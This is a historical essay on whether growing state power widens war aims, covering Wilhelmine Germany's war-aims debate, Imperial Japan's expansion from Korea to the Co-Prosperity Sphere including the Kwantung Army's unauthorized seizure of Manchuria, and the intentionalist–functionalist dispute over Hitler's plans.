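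Gerhard Ritter, the leading conservative historian of his generation in West Germany, replied that Fischer had mistaken fear for ambition. Ritter thought the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, backed Austria-Hungary in 1914 because he feared Germany would be isolated if its only reliable ally collapsed. He put much of the blame on the army, whose single war plan required an early attack on France through Belgium. He also accused Fischer of attributing the generals' aims to a cautious chancellor.

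Wehler accepted much of Fischer's account but put the causes inside Germany, extending his own argument about Bismarck's colonies. Landowners and industrialists faced a growing socialist movement, and in his view they used the fleet and world policy to unite the middle classes behind the monarchy. Snyder's theory of bargaining between interest groups fits this period well. Industry and the navy got their ships, landowners got higher grain tariffs in 1902, and the combination antagonized both Britain and Russia. If Wehler is right, growth widened Germany's aims through social conflict at home. Geoff Eley and other critics object that much of the nationalist pressure came from below, from associations that attacked the government for doing too little.

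Other historians think that German leaders chose war in 1914 because they expected Germany to become weaker. Russia had begun a rearmament programme that it planned to finish in 1917. According to Fischer's *Germany's Aims in the First World War*, Moltke said on 1 June 1914, "We are ready, and the sooner it comes, the better for us." He also asked the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, to bring about a preventive war. Jagow refused, but later admitted that Moltke's words had influenced him during the July crisis.

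The case for preventive war depends heavily on whether war is coming anyway. Suppose that German leaders expected a 40 percent chance of losing a war in 1914 and a 70 percent chance of losing one in 1917. If war was certain, fighting at once was safer. But if there was only a 40 percent chance that war would ever come, waiting carried a 28 percent risk of defeat (0.4 × 0.7), well below the 40 percent risk of fighting in 1914. Bismarck had said in 1888 that a war that seemed certain might never happen, but Moltke and many of his colleagues had stopped believing this.

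On this reading, the outbreak of war is poor evidence that growing power widens aims. Germany had grown rapidly relative to Britain and France, but its leaders acted because they expected it to decline relative to Russia. Keir Lieber disagrees in *The New History of World War I and What It Means*, an article in International Security. He argues that Germany's leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and knew it would probably be long and bloody. Van Evera attributes much of Europe's expansion to a mistaken belief that conquest was easy, but if Lieber is right, that belief did not mislead Germany's leaders.

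Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) returns to the view that several powers shared responsibility for the war. Clark gives more attention to Serbian nationalists, Russia's early mobilization and France's encouragement of Russia, and describes leaders in several capitals who took risks without understanding where these would lead. Critics reply that he understates the importance of Germany's promise of unconditional support to Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July 1914, without which Austria-Hungary would probably not have gone to war.

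In Schimmelpenninck van der Oye's judgement, Fischer seems to have mostly won the original debate, and by the mid-1970s many of his views were mainstream. According to *Russian War Guilt* in the Claremont Review of Books, Fischer's thesis survives in a modified form. Few historians now believe that Germany decided on war in December 1912. Many still assign the largest share of responsibility to Berlin and Vienna, but they disagree about whether German leaders acted from ambition, fear or both.

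### Whether war aims followed success

The war allows a closer test, because Germany's prospects rose and fell several times in four years while its institutions changed much less. Labs applied offensive realism to this kind of change in *Fighting for more* (1994), a doctoral thesis that he developed into the article *Beyond Victory* (1997). He argued that governments revise their aims as they fight. Success makes further gains easier, because their armies are already mobilized and a beaten enemy can resist less. He therefore expected leaders to widen their aims when they are winning and think the risks acceptable, and to narrow them when their prospects worsen.

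The Korean War is a clear example. Ellis (2026) describes in *The United States and the Causes of War* how the United States set out to free South Korea but, after quick success in 1950, decided to unify the whole peninsula. China then intervened.

The German record is more mixed. The table draws mainly on 1914-1918-online and separates the civilian government from the generals and the annexationist movement outside government.

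| Date | Germany's prospects | Aims of the civilian government | Aims of the generals and annexationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 1914 | Victory over France seems near | Briey, a dependent Belgium, a customs union | Also Belgian Flanders, France up to the Somme, Poland and the Baltic provinces |
| 1915 | Stalemate in the west | A separate peace, even if Russia keeps Poland and the Baltic provinces | Large annexations in east and west |
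| Early 1916 | Attempts at a separate peace have failed | Control over Belgium, Poland and the Baltic provinces | Large annexations in east and west |
| Late 1916 | The chancellor thinks victory in the west impossible | Roughly the old borders in the west, gains in the east | Wider annexations than before |
| September 1917 | The submarine campaign has failed | Full Belgian independence, gains in the east | Annexations in east and west |
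| March 1918 | Russia has left the war | Eastern gains to trade in a general peace | A German-controlled area from Belgium to Ukraine |
| August–October 1918 | Defeat in the west | Easier terms for Russia, then peace on Wilson's terms | An armistice, once the army can no longer win |

The civilians' aims mostly moved as Labs would expect. WBUR's *Lost History* (2012) attributes the September Programme to the prospect of victory on the Marne, and the chancellor cut his demands soon after the army lost that battle. The exception is early 1916, when the government raised its demands after its peace approaches failed rather than after a decisive victory. If the Allies would not negotiate, the government had less to gain from moderation.

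The annexationists are strong evidence against Labs's argument. Nils Löffelbein, in 1914-1918-online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), finds that their territorial claims grew as the war went worse for Germany. In June 1915, with the western front deadlocked, 1,347 prominent Germans signed a petition for large annexations. The generals Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff, who took over the high command in August 1916, also kept their annexationist aims as the chances of victory fell.

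The political scientist Hein Goemans offers an explanation for this in *War and Punishment* (2000). Goemans argues that democracies and autocracies will usually try to get out of a war they are losing, but regimes that share power among a few groups and exclude most of the population may fight on. Their leaders expect severe punishment even for a modest defeat, so a worse defeat would leave them little worse off. They may therefore gamble on a small chance of a great victory, with enough gains to compensate the public for its losses. Löffelbein reports that Bethmann Hollweg similarly feared the population would not accept a peace without reward after so many deaths, and that he kept promising annexations in public while seeking much less in private.

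His public promises are therefore a poor guide to his aims, and historians disagree about how moderate he was in private. Löffelbein thinks the terms behind the peace offer of late 1916 were so harsh that the Allies were bound to reject them. 1914-1918-online's broader article treats the offer as serious and reports that the chancellor no longer insisted even on Briey. Both accounts agree that he wanted less than the generals did, so what "Germany" wanted depended on who was winning the argument in Berlin. In July 1917 the high command helped force him from office.

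### Brest-Litovsk

Germany's territorial aims peaked after revolution destroyed Russia's ability to fight. Susanne Schattenberg's *Brest-Litovsk, Treaty of* (1914-1918-online, 2014) follows the negotiations, which began in December 1917. Both sides appealed to national self-determination, and each told the other to withdraw its troops from Russia's occupied western regions. On 10 February 1918 the Soviet negotiator, Leon Trotsky, declared "no war – no peace" and left without signing. The German army resumed its advance eight days later, and on 3 March the Soviet government accepted terms under which Russia lost eighteen provinces and almost 30 percent of its pre-war population.

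Success clearly widened Germany's demands, as Labs would predict, but it is less clear that it created new aims. The Pan-German League, the main radical nationalist lobby, had called for settlement in the east since 1914, so for its members Russia's collapse made an old aim achievable. But Ludendorff's ambitions grew with his victories, and German planners began to imagine an area under German rule from the Bay of Biscay to the Urals. Civilian leaders mostly saw the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk as something to bargain with in negotiations with the western powers.

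Fear also contributed to Germany's war aims. France and Britain had agreed in 1916 on plans to discriminate against German trade after the war, and German leaders wanted territory and markets to protect them against this. Germany's treatment of Russia then convinced Woodrow Wilson that a German promise to respect his principles would not be enough, and he joined his allies in demanding a change of regime. The Allies had also expanded their aims after military success. The French government decided to demand the Saarland, a German coal region, after holding Verdun and making a promising start on the Somme in 1916.

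In August 1918, as its armies retreated in the west, Germany signed another treaty with Russia, accepting that Ukraine might one day return to Russian rule. In October a new chancellor, Prince Max von Baden, asked for peace on the basis of Wilson's Fourteen Points. He still expected Germany to have great influence in Poland and the Baltic states, because self-determination would keep them out of Russian control.

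## Imperial Japan, 1890–1945

In March 1890 Yamagata Aritomo, a general and Japan's prime minister, sent his cabinet a memorandum on what the country had to defend. He wrote that every state has a *line of sovereignty*, the edge of its own territory, and a *line of interest*, which takes in neighbouring areas whose condition closely affects that territory's safety. He argued that a state had to defend both lines to stay independent, by force if other means failed, and that the focus of Japan's line of interest was Korea. By 1942 Japanese troops were fighting as far away as Burma and the Solomon Islands.

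### Yamagata's two lines

Yamagata's doctrine has no obvious stopping point if a state annexes its area of interest instead of trying to keep it neutral. If Japan annexed Korea, its line of sovereignty would move to the Yalu River, and Manchuria, on the other bank, would then fit his definition of an area of interest.

Muranaka (2004), in *The Background of the National-Defense Strategy Conversion in Japan*, follows other scholars in tracing the two lines to Lorenz von Stein, a political scientist in Vienna whom Yamagata visited during a European tour in 1888–89. Stein told him that Japan should not occupy Korea but should stop anyone else from doing so, because a neutral Korea would meet all of Japan's security needs there. Muranaka explains that the peninsula mattered so much because a hostile fleet could sail from Pusan to the Japanese island of Tsushima in about two hours, while Japanese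 ships from Shimonoseki would need about five.

Japan's interest in Korea predated 1890. In 1873 the government seriously considered invading it, and opponents argued that Japan was too poor and too weak. The concerns Yamagata expressed in his papers changed as the army grew. In 1871 he reported that Japan's troops could do little more than keep order at home, and he asked for coastal forts. By 1883 he was treating China as the likely enemy, and by 1888 he was worrying about Russia's planned railway across Siberia. The army had about 60,000 men by then, roughly twice its peacetime strength under the conscription law of 1873.

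Japan's leaders seem to have wanted control of Korea before they could pursue it, since they recorded both the wish and the cost that ruled it out. But the threats they described were also growing, so we can't tell from the papers how much of the change came from Japan's own strength. The generals Miura Gorō and Soga Sukenori disagreed with Yamagata and wanted to keep a purely defensive strategy, and the first elected parliament, which met in November 1890, fought him over the budget until they compromised, according to Shingetsu News Agency's *Aritomo Yamagata and the First Elected Diet* (2023).

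### From Korea to Manchuria

The table gives the main steps of Japan's expansion and what each one left it to protect or seek next.

| Date | What Japan took or demanded | What it then had to protect or obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1895 | Taiwan, the Pescadores and, briefly, the Liaodong Peninsula; an end to Chinese authority over Korea | Its influence in Korea, now against Russia |
| 1905 | Control of Korea's foreign relations, southern Sakhalin, and Russia's lease and railway in southern Manchuria | The railway and the Japanese who worked on it |
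| 1910 | Korea | A land border with Manchuria |
| 1915 | Longer leases in Manchuria, Germany's rights in Shandong, influence over the Chinese government | Privileges that Chinese nationalists rejected |
| 1931–32 | Manchuria | Borders with north China and the Soviet Union |
| 1937–38 | North China, the main ports and much of the Yangtze valley | Supplies for a long war |
| 1940–42 | A "Co-Prosperity Sphere" in East and Southeast Asia | Oil fields and sea routes, against the United States |

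Japan deliberately chose its first war, against China. In 1894 China sent troops to help the Korean king put down a rebellion. Japan sent troops too and refused to withdraw them until Korea accepted internal reforms. *One Hundred Years after Japan's Forced Annexation of Korea* describes this demand as plain interference, which Japan justified as a civilizing mission. Andrew Greve and Jack Levy instead emphasize Japan's desire for status. In the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed in April 1895, China recognized Korean independence and also gave up Taiwan and Liaodong, neither of which Yamagata had named as the focus of Japan's interest. Japan's demands had grown with its victories, as Labs would expect.

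Six days later Russia, Germany and France "advised" Japan to return Liaodong, and Japan complied. Its leaders still wanted the peninsula after this Triple Intervention, but Russia leased part of it in 1898. Hudson Institute's *Asian Shadows* reports that Japan's growing strength alarmed Russia, which turned its attention from Europe to Asia and occupied Manchuria in 1900. Russia had begun the Siberian railway before the war, so Japan did not create this threat alone. But by driving China out of Korea, Japan came to face Russia there, a stronger rival than China had been.

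Japanese officials in the field made things worse. According to Weapons and Warfare, Yamagata, who was commanding an army, ordered an advance on the Manchurian city of Mukden in December 1894 without telling headquarters, which found out four days later. In October 1895 Miura, by then Japan's minister in Seoul, organized the murder of Korea's queen. Historians disagree about how much the government in Tokyo knew beforehand. The Korean king later took refuge in the Russian legation.

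In 1903 Japan offered to recognize Russia's railway interests in Manchuria if Russia recognized Japan's dominance in Korea. The talks failed, and Japan attacked in February 1904. Under the 1905 Treaty of Portsmouth, it received the Russian lease in Liaodong and the South Manchuria Railway, with 1,129 kilometres of track. Most Japanese leaders came to think they could not give up Manchuria, which they had been willing to leave to Russia in 1903. Japan's new holdings there explain this change better than any plan for Manchuria does.

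The cabinet in Tokyo approved the annexation of Korea in principle in July 1909, and Japan carried it out in 1910. Japan had by then controlled Korea's foreign relations for four years and met growing armed resistance. Britain, the United States and Russia had already accepted Japanese dominance there, so annexation carried little diplomatic risk. Stein had thought Korean neutrality sufficient, but by 1910 Japanese leaders wanted sovereignty. Japan had the power to control Korea, but its leaders seem to have made ruling it as part of Japan an aim only as other arrangements failed.

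Muranaka attributes each of these decisions to Yamagata's doctrine. Leaders used its line of interest to justify the wars with China and Russia. The national defence policy of 1907 made attack its guiding principle and named Russia as a likely enemy because Russia might try to return to Korea. This shows that the doctrine was useful to leaders, but they could have used it in the same way if they wanted Korea for other reasons.

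### The Twenty-One Demands

The First World War gave Japan a chance to expand with much less fighting. Japan took Germany's base at Kiaochow in 1914, and in January 1915 it presented China with twenty-one demands in five groups. The first four groups dealt mainly with Shandong, southern Manchuria, Inner Mongolia and an ironworks. The fifth would have placed Japanese advisers in the Chinese government and Japanese police in some Chinese districts.

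Japan could pursue its aims in China in 1915 because the European powers were busy fighting one another, which explains the timing of the Twenty-One Demands. Earlier gains explain some of the content, since Japan's lease on Liaodong was due to expire in 1923 and Japan wanted to extend it to 99 years. Japan told China to keep the demands secret and left the fifth group out of the version it gave to Britain, its ally. When the full text leaked, Japan dropped most of the fifth group and forced China to accept the remaining demands. Japan had hidden the demands only for months, so the secrecy was ordinary diplomatic deception and not evidence of a long-term plan.

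### The restraint of the 1920s

By 1921 Japan was stronger in East Asia than it had ever been. Germany had lost its possessions there, Russia was in civil war, and Japanese industry had boomed while European firms were cut off from Asian markets. If the strong claim is right, Japan should have made larger demands over the next decade.

Between 1921 and 1925, Japan accepted limits and gave up territory. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, it agreed to keep its battle fleet to three-fifths the size of the American or British one. It also signed the Nine-Power Treaty, promising to respect China's independence and territory. In 1922 it returned Kiaochow to China and withdrew from the Siberian mainland, where it had sent more than 70,000 troops in 1918, far more than its allies had expected. Its troops left northern Sakhalin in 1925.

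Cost explains part of Japan's restraint in the 1920s. Military spending had reached nearly half of the central government's budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, argued that Japan could not fight the United States because only the United States could lend it the money to do so. But Japan also held back when using force would have taken little effort. In 1927, when Chinese soldiers attacked foreigners in Nanjing, British and American warships shelled the city and the Japanese ships there did not join in. Shidehara Kijūrō, foreign minister for much of the decade, favoured trade, cooperation with other powers and staying out of China's internal politics. Trade averaged about 35 percent of Japan's economy in the ten years before 1931, according to Anderson, so Japan had a clear material interest in this policy.

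The restraint had limits. Shidehara defended Japan's existing rights in Manchuria, and a different government sent troops back to Shandong in 1927 and 1928. Japan had reduced its peripheral aims but kept its central ones. Even so, a strong state had given up land it already occupied, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim.

Some contemporaries thought Japan was hiding a plan of conquest. In 1929 a document appeared in China that was supposedly a secret plan by the prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, to conquer Manchuria, then China, then the world. *Stalin, Japan, and the Struggle for Supremacy over China, 1894–1945* calls this "Tanaka Memorial" a forgery, as most historians do. Without it, there is little evidence that the governments of the 1920s were hiding such a plan.

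Resentment is easier to document. The western powers blocked Japan's proposal for a racial equality clause in 1919, and Townsend (2011), in *Japan's Quest for Empire 1931*, attributes later Japanese aggression to frustration with a world order that seemed to favour the West. The Depression then undermined the case for relying on trade. In Legro's terms, the governing idea had failed and a replacement was ready, because army officers had been arguing for years that Japan should take what it needed.

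### The Kwantung Army takes Manchuria

The Kwantung Army, which guarded the Liaodong lease and the railway, had 10,400 men, facing about 250,000 under Zhang Xueliang, the ruler of Manchuria. In 1929, two Kwantung Army staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishirō, began planning to conquer all of Manchuria. Ishiwara expected an apocalyptic war with the United States and wanted Manchuria's resources for it. In May 1931 he wrote that the army could create a pretext and "force the nation to go along".

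Anderson shows that the government had little control over the armed forces, which under the constitution answered to the emperor, not to the cabinet. A minister of war or the navy could bring down a cabinet by resigning. The army was also the main source of news from Manchuria. Still, the cabinet's problem was lack of control rather than slow communication. On 15 September 1931 the consul in Mukden telegraphed that the army was preparing to act, and Tokyo sent a general to stop it. An accomplice at army headquarters warned the plotters, who moved the attack forward from 27 to 18 September. Itagaki had the general taken out to dinner, where he drank until he passed out.

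That night a Kwantung Army lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway, and the army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks. The cabinet met the next morning and ordered the army not to widen the fighting. The prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, feared a Soviet attack, economic sanctions and isolation. The army kept advancing, and by February 1932 it had taken a region more than 250 times the size of the leased territory, and 2,530 Japanese had died.

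The leaders' fears did not come true. Zhang had told his troops not to resist, the Soviet Union proposed a non-aggression pact, and the western powers did little. At home, the press and public celebrated. Army extremists plotted coups in March and October 1931, and planned to kill Wakatsuki and Shidehara in the second. The cabinet fell in December, and its party lost 127 seats in the February 1932 election. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, took a harder line on Manchuria but hesitated to recognize Manchukuo, the puppet state the army set up in March. Young officers killed him in May, and Japan recognized Manchukuo in September.

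The cabinet was drawn into this expansion. Its ministers had opposed the conquest beforehand, and Japan kept the territory once holding it looked safe and giving it up looked dangerous. Ishiwara and Itagaki had long wanted the conquest and had hidden that aim, mainly from their own government. Which explanation fits the conquest therefore depends on whose aims count as Japan's.

Anderson compares Manchuria with Fiume, an Adriatic port that the Italian poet Gabriele D'Annunzio seized in September 1919 with soldiers who had disobeyed orders. D'Annunzio, like the officers who seized Manchuria, was a hero at home, and Italian ministers, like Japanese ones, feared assassins and coups. But the United States refused to accept the seizure, and Italy badly needed American loans. In December 1920 the Italian navy shelled D'Annunzio's palace, and he left. The comparison suggests that firm foreign resistance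 can reverse an unauthorized conquest even when the conquest is popular at home. But this is only one pair of cases, and Manchuria, with 30 million people, was far larger than Fiume, a city of 50,000.

### How often agents expand without orders

Manchuria is one of 258 cases of great-power expansion between 1816 and 2014 in Anderson's data. He counts only forcible gains of territory that another political entity inhabited or claimed and that the great power meant to keep, which excludes purchases and temporary occupations. He could establish who gave the orders in 251 cases, and in 55 of these (22 percent), agents acted without authorization from the capital.

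| | Share of gains begun without authorization |
|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 38% |
| High risk of trouble with other powers | 9% |
| Low risk | 32% |

Manchuria is unusual among Anderson's cases because it had the telegraph and belonged to China, which he classes as a regional power. It is also the last case on his list. The only other Japanese cases are the Caroline, Mariana and Marshall islands, which Japan's navy took from Germany in October 1914. Taiwan, Korea and the conquests after 1932 are not on the list, so disobedient agents can account directly for only a small part of Japan's expansion.

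Relative power does not predict which gains were unauthorized. The great powers that made unauthorized gains held an average of 16 percent of the world's military and economic capabilities, against 14 percent in the other cases, and the difference is not statistically significant. Power could still affect unauthorized expansion. All the cases are successful expansions by great powers, so they cannot be used to test whether growing states acquire more frontiers on which an officer might disobey. Anderson also had to leave out attempts that failed or that the capital rejected. He thinks the 22 percent of gains counted as unauthorized is probably too low, since governments have reason to hide that they lost control.

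### From Manchukuo to the Co-Prosperity Sphere

After taking Manchuria, the army wanted a buffer to protect it. It pushed Chinese forces out of the area south of the Great Wall in 1933 and spent the next few years trying to detach north China from the Chinese government. In 1936 Ishiwara, now a senior planner in Tokyo, told Kwantung Army officers to stop operations in Inner Mongolia. One of them replied that they were only following his example in Manchuria.

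On 7 July 1937 Japanese and Chinese troops exchanged fire near the Marco Polo Bridge outside Beijing. Nobody has shown that Tokyo planned the clash, but the cabinet quickly sent reinforcements. Ishiwara opposed a wider war because he wanted to prepare for one with the Soviet Union. Japan hardened its peace terms after capturing Nanjing in December, and in January 1938 the prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, announced that Japan would no longer deal with China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek. The army's General Staff had wanted to keep negotiating. Civilian leaders were now asking for more than the army's planners were, unlike in 1931, when soldiers had forced a conquest on reluctant civilians.

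Historians tend to weigh such events differently depending on the question they start with. In Kitaoka, Kawashima and colleagues' *Japan-China Joint History Research Report* (2011), Chinese researchers focused on the substance of each incident and Japanese researchers on how it came about. A close study of how a clash began will show more accidents and disobedience, while a history of the whole invasion will show more continuity. Both can be accurate, because leaders may choose to continue a war that began by accident.

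Japan expanded its aims for the last time in 1940. Germany defeated France and the Netherlands that spring, leaving Indochina and the oil-rich Dutch East Indies poorly defended. In August the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, announced a "Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere", and in September Japan moved troops into northern Indochina and allied itself with Germany and Italy. *The Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere* attributes the announcement to Japan's interests broadening to a "Greater" Asia that included the south. Few Japanese leaders in the 1920s had thought of ruling the Dutch East Indies, so for most of them the aim was new, although the timing suggests an existing aim that had become easier to achieve.

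### Resources or coalitions

Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) attributes much of Japan's expansion to its search for economic self-sufficiency. Many Japanese officers concluded from Germany's defeat in 1918 that a country dependent on imports would lose a long war. Japan had little oil or iron ore, and its need for both grew with its industry. This is one way a state's rise can create new aims, because a larger economy has more to lose if foreign suppliers stop selling.

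Conquest made the problem worse because the war in China used up fuel and metal faster than the conquered areas could supply them. Japan then needed still more from abroad, mostly from the United States. In this way, the search for self-sufficiency produced drawn-in expansion without any officer having to disobey. But the need for imports does not by itself lead to conquest, since Shidehara had tried to meet it through trade, as Japan did again after its defeat. Officers also had to believe that other countries would one day cut off Japan's supplies.

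Snyder's theory of bargaining coalitions explains why Japan took on so many enemies at once. The army wanted to prepare for war with the Soviet Union, and the navy wanted to expand south, which justified a fleet big enough to fight the United States. A policy statement of August 1936 endorsed both programmes. In 1938 the two services still had different enemies in mind. *The Failure of Hirota's Policy*, from the judgment of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, reports that the army's General Staff agreed in principle to a new alliance with Germany, provided that its main target was the Soviet Union. Snyder contrasts this rivalry with the period before 1912, when a small group of elder statesmen could weigh the costs of expansion for the country as a whole.

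That contrast fits how carefully Japan chose its wars of 1894 and 1904, but it does not explain why Japan fought them. Anderson's account of Manchuria explains one decisive step but not the choices that followed. James Crowley, in *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966), argued that responsible ministers and senior officers, not junior plotters, made most of the important decisions of the 1930s. His argument fits the record after 1937 better than the events of 1931.

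Japan's leaders took their largest gamble, the attack on Pearl Harbor, in December 1941 because they expected Japan to be weaker every month they waited. The United States, which supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, had cut off the supply after Japan occupied southern Indochina in July. American shipyards were already building a fleet that Japan could not match. None of the accounts above attributes the attack mainly to Japan's growing power.

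## Nazi Germany and the dispute over whether its aims were planned

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, when the Treaty of Versailles still limited the German army to 100,000 men. By March 1939 he had taken Austria and the Czech lands without a war, and in June 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union. Nazi Germany is the clearest case for telling concealed aims from new ones, because Hitler wrote about foreign policy at length before he had power, and officers later took notes on what he told them in private. The aim of conquering the east was concealed if he already held it in the 1920s and hid it once in office, and new if his talk of the east was only a slogan until success made conquest look possible.

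### What Hitler wrote while he was powerless

In *Mein Kampf*, which he began in prison in 1924 after a failed coup, Hitler rejected the colonial and commercial policy of the old German Empire. He proposed instead to "turn our gaze toward the land in the east", by which he meant mainly Russia and the states on its border. He expected Russia to collapse because, in his racial theory, a Germanic upper class had held the country together and the Jews, whom he blamed for the Russian Revolution, could not. According to German History in Documents and Images, two chapters of the second volume set out his plans for conquering "living space" in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union.

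Hitler returned to the subject after the Nazis won only 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928. HistoryNet reports that he blamed the result on rivals' attacks on his wish for an alliance with Italy, and spent part of the summer dictating a 324-page defence of his foreign policy. He argued that Germany should conquer huge areas for farming and settlement instead of trying to recover the much smaller territory it had lost at Versailles.

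Historians call this text the Second Book. According to the catalogue description of the 1961 English edition, *Hitler's secret book*, the party's publishing house kept it in a safe, under strict orders not to publish it or show it to anyone. An American officer confiscated it in 1945, and researchers identified it for certain in 1958.

Hitler originally meant both books for readers, so neither is a private confession. But he had little to gain from defending an unpopular policy after losing an election, which makes the Second Book hard to dismiss as an attempt to win votes. Hitler also repeated the programme in speeches between 1926 and 1930, though it made little impression on the public, according to the German historian Andreas Hillgruber. Extracts from his work and Ian Kershaw's appear side by side in *Was World War II the Result of Hitler's Master Plan?*

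### What he said in office

As chancellor, Hitler sounded much more moderate. On 17 May 1933 he told the Reichstag that Germany respected other nations and had no wish to turn Poles or Frenchmen into Germans. On 21 May 1935 he denied wanting to annex Austria and promised to respect the demilitarized Rhineland. He sent troops into the Rhineland ten months later and annexed Austria in 1938.

Hitler had already told his commanders something different on 3 February 1933, four days after taking office. According to notes by General Curt Liebmann, he said Germany might use its power, once regained, to win new export markets, but that it would probably be better to conquer living space in the east and ruthlessly Germanize it. He also warned that the years of rearmament would be the most dangerous, because France would attack if it had real statesmen, which gave him an obvious reason to sound peaceful.

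In November 1938 Hitler told a closed meeting of German newspaper editors that circumstances had forced him for years to talk almost only of peace. He may have been claiming more foresight than he had, but the notes from 1933 support his account. After German troops entered Prague in March 1939, his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, instructed the press not to use the term "world empire" yet, because it was "reserved for later eventualities".

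Hitler's public demands could also be misleading. From March 1936 he repeatedly called for the return of Germany's African colonies, but he drew back when Britain tried to start concrete negotiations in 1937–38. Hillgruber explains that Hitler wanted colonies only after he controlled continental Europe. An observer who took the demand literally would have thought that Germany's main ambitions lay overseas.

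Hitler's conduct therefore fits concealed aims, with the complication that he had published the most important one before he began to hide it.

### The Hossbach memorandum

On 5 November 1937 Hitler met his foreign minister, his war minister and the heads of the army, navy and air force. His adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting five days later. In Hossbach's *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937), Hitler asks his listeners to treat what he says as his last will and testament if he dies.

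He began with food. Germany could not grow enough for its people, and its imports came by sea routes that Britain controlled. He thought the only remedy was more farmland in Europe, which Germany could obtain only by force. He then described three cases:

- If no better opportunity arose, Germany would act by 1943–45 at the latest, because other countries' rearmament would weaken its relative position after that.
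- If civil strife in France tied down the French army, Germany would attack Czechoslovakia at once.
- If France became involved in a war with another state, Germany would also attack Czechoslovakia, perhaps as early as 1938.

Austria and Czechoslovakia were the first targets. Hitler calculated that taking them would give Germany enough men for about 12 new divisions and, if it expelled 3 million of their inhabitants, food for 5 to 6 million people.

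The war minister, Werner von Blomberg, and the head of the army, Werner von Fritsch, insisted that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. They pointed out that France would be stronger on Germany's western border even if it were also fighting Italy. The foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, doubted that such a war was near. Hossbach records no objection to conquest as such.

The Nuremberg prosecutors used the notes as evidence of a plan for aggression, introducing them in November 1945 as one of the most "striking and revealing" documents the Allies had captured, according to a transcript on PHDN, a French website on Holocaust history. But Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, explain that the service chiefs had sought the meeting themselves because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. Neither of the French crises that Hitler imagined took place, and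 Russia appears in the notes only as a power that might intervene.

The memorandum is therefore poor evidence that Hitler had a timetable, but much better evidence that he was ready to start wars for land before Germany was strong enough to fight Britain and France.

### Plan or opportunism

In *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961), the British historian A. J. P. Taylor disputed the idea that Hitler followed a plan. He described Hitler as a fairly traditional German statesman who wanted to restore his country's "natural" weight in Europe and waited for others to give him openings. In Taylor's account, the Austrian chancellor brought on the crisis of March 1938, and local Nazis built up the one in the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Taylor thought Germany's limited rearmament in 1939 proved that Hitler was not considering a general war.

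Hugh Trevor-Roper had argued the opposite in a lecture in Munich in November 1959. He thought Hitler had described an eastern empire in the 1920s and then set out to build it. Horiuchi (2013) discusses the lecture in *Hitler's War Aims Argued by Trevor-Roper*. Robertson's collection *The Origins of the Second World War* (1971) reprints Trevor-Roper's attack on Taylor and Taylor's reply.

Taylor dismissed Hitler's speech at the Hossbach meeting as a manoeuvre to isolate Hjalmar Schacht, the economics minister, who opposed spending more on arms. Trevor-Roper replied that it would be odd for Hitler to share daydreams with the men who would have to fight the war. Taylor was right to ask why Hitler made the speech, but Hitler could have had a tactical motive and still meant what he said. Taylor's reply also quoted a passage from his book in which he allowed that conquest in the east might have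 been a step towards conquering western Europe or the world, and added, "No one can tell."

Trevor-Roper's view became known as intentionalism, because it explains German policy by Hitler's intentions. Hillgruber developed it in the most detail, arguing that Hitler had a programme in stages. Hitler would first strengthen Germany in central Europe, peacefully as far as possible, and then defeat France and conquer European Russia. A large navy and African colonies would follow, making Germany a world power. The next generation would fight the United States for world dominance. Until Germany controlled the continent's food and raw materials, it had to fight one enemy at a time in short wars.

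In this programme, Britain was to be an ally or at least neutral. Hitler would put off his overseas ambitions, and Britain would let him dominate Europe in return. Klaus Hildebrand, another intentionalist, also argued that Hitler had a programme of stages. He stressed that its early steps matched what many conservative diplomats and officers already wanted.

Functionalists, or structuralists, look instead at how the Nazi movement and state worked. Martin Broszat argued that until 1939 living space in the east was mostly an "ideological metaphor", which gave Hitler's followers a reason for constant activity. In his view, the movement could hold its rival groups together only by keeping up its momentum, and this gradually turned a distant vision into a real goal. Hans Mommsen described Nazi policy as "expansion without object", a phrase he took from the economist Joseph Schumpeter. He thought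 that Hitler improvised with his prestige in mind, and that historians see consistency because they know what happened later.

If Broszat is right, conquest in the east became a real aim during Germany's rise, so it would count as a new aim. However, the pressure for one success after another also resembles cases in which a state is drawn into expanding.

### What each side explains badly

Intentionalists have the most trouble explaining the war with Britain. Hitler's programme depended on keeping Britain out of a war, yet in September 1939 he was at war with it. His navy had just begun a building plan that ran to 1944–46 and included 10 capital ships, 4 aircraft carriers and 249 submarines. Hillgruber himself points out that the general staff had no guidelines for operations beyond the Polish campaign. He therefore treats the war with Britain as a failure of the programme. That is reasonable,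 but the claim that Hitler followed a programme is hard to refute when any tactic or failure can be reconciled with it.

Poland is also a problem for the view that Hitler had long planned to invade the Soviet Union. It lay between the two countries, so a real invasion plan should have settled what to do about Poland. Broszat found no sign of clear thinking on this before 1939. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in 1934 and later tried to recruit it as a junior partner.

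Functionalists have trouble explaining why the results so closely matched what Hitler had written. In September 1933 the foreign ministry suggested restoring good relations with the Soviet Union, which had been useful to Germany in the 1920s. Hitler refused, and he rejected Soviet overtures again in March 1934, though a pure opportunist would at least have explored them.

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 is even harder to explain as opportunism, because Britain was still fighting and the Soviet Union was sending Germany grain and oil under the pact of 1939. Taylor's book treats the attack as a "gratuitous" departure from Hitler's earlier patience and ends there. Trevor-Roper answers that Hitler wanted land for German settlers, not just goods. Hitler said it would be a crime to sacrifice a quarter of a million men merely to exploit natural riches "in a capitalist way".

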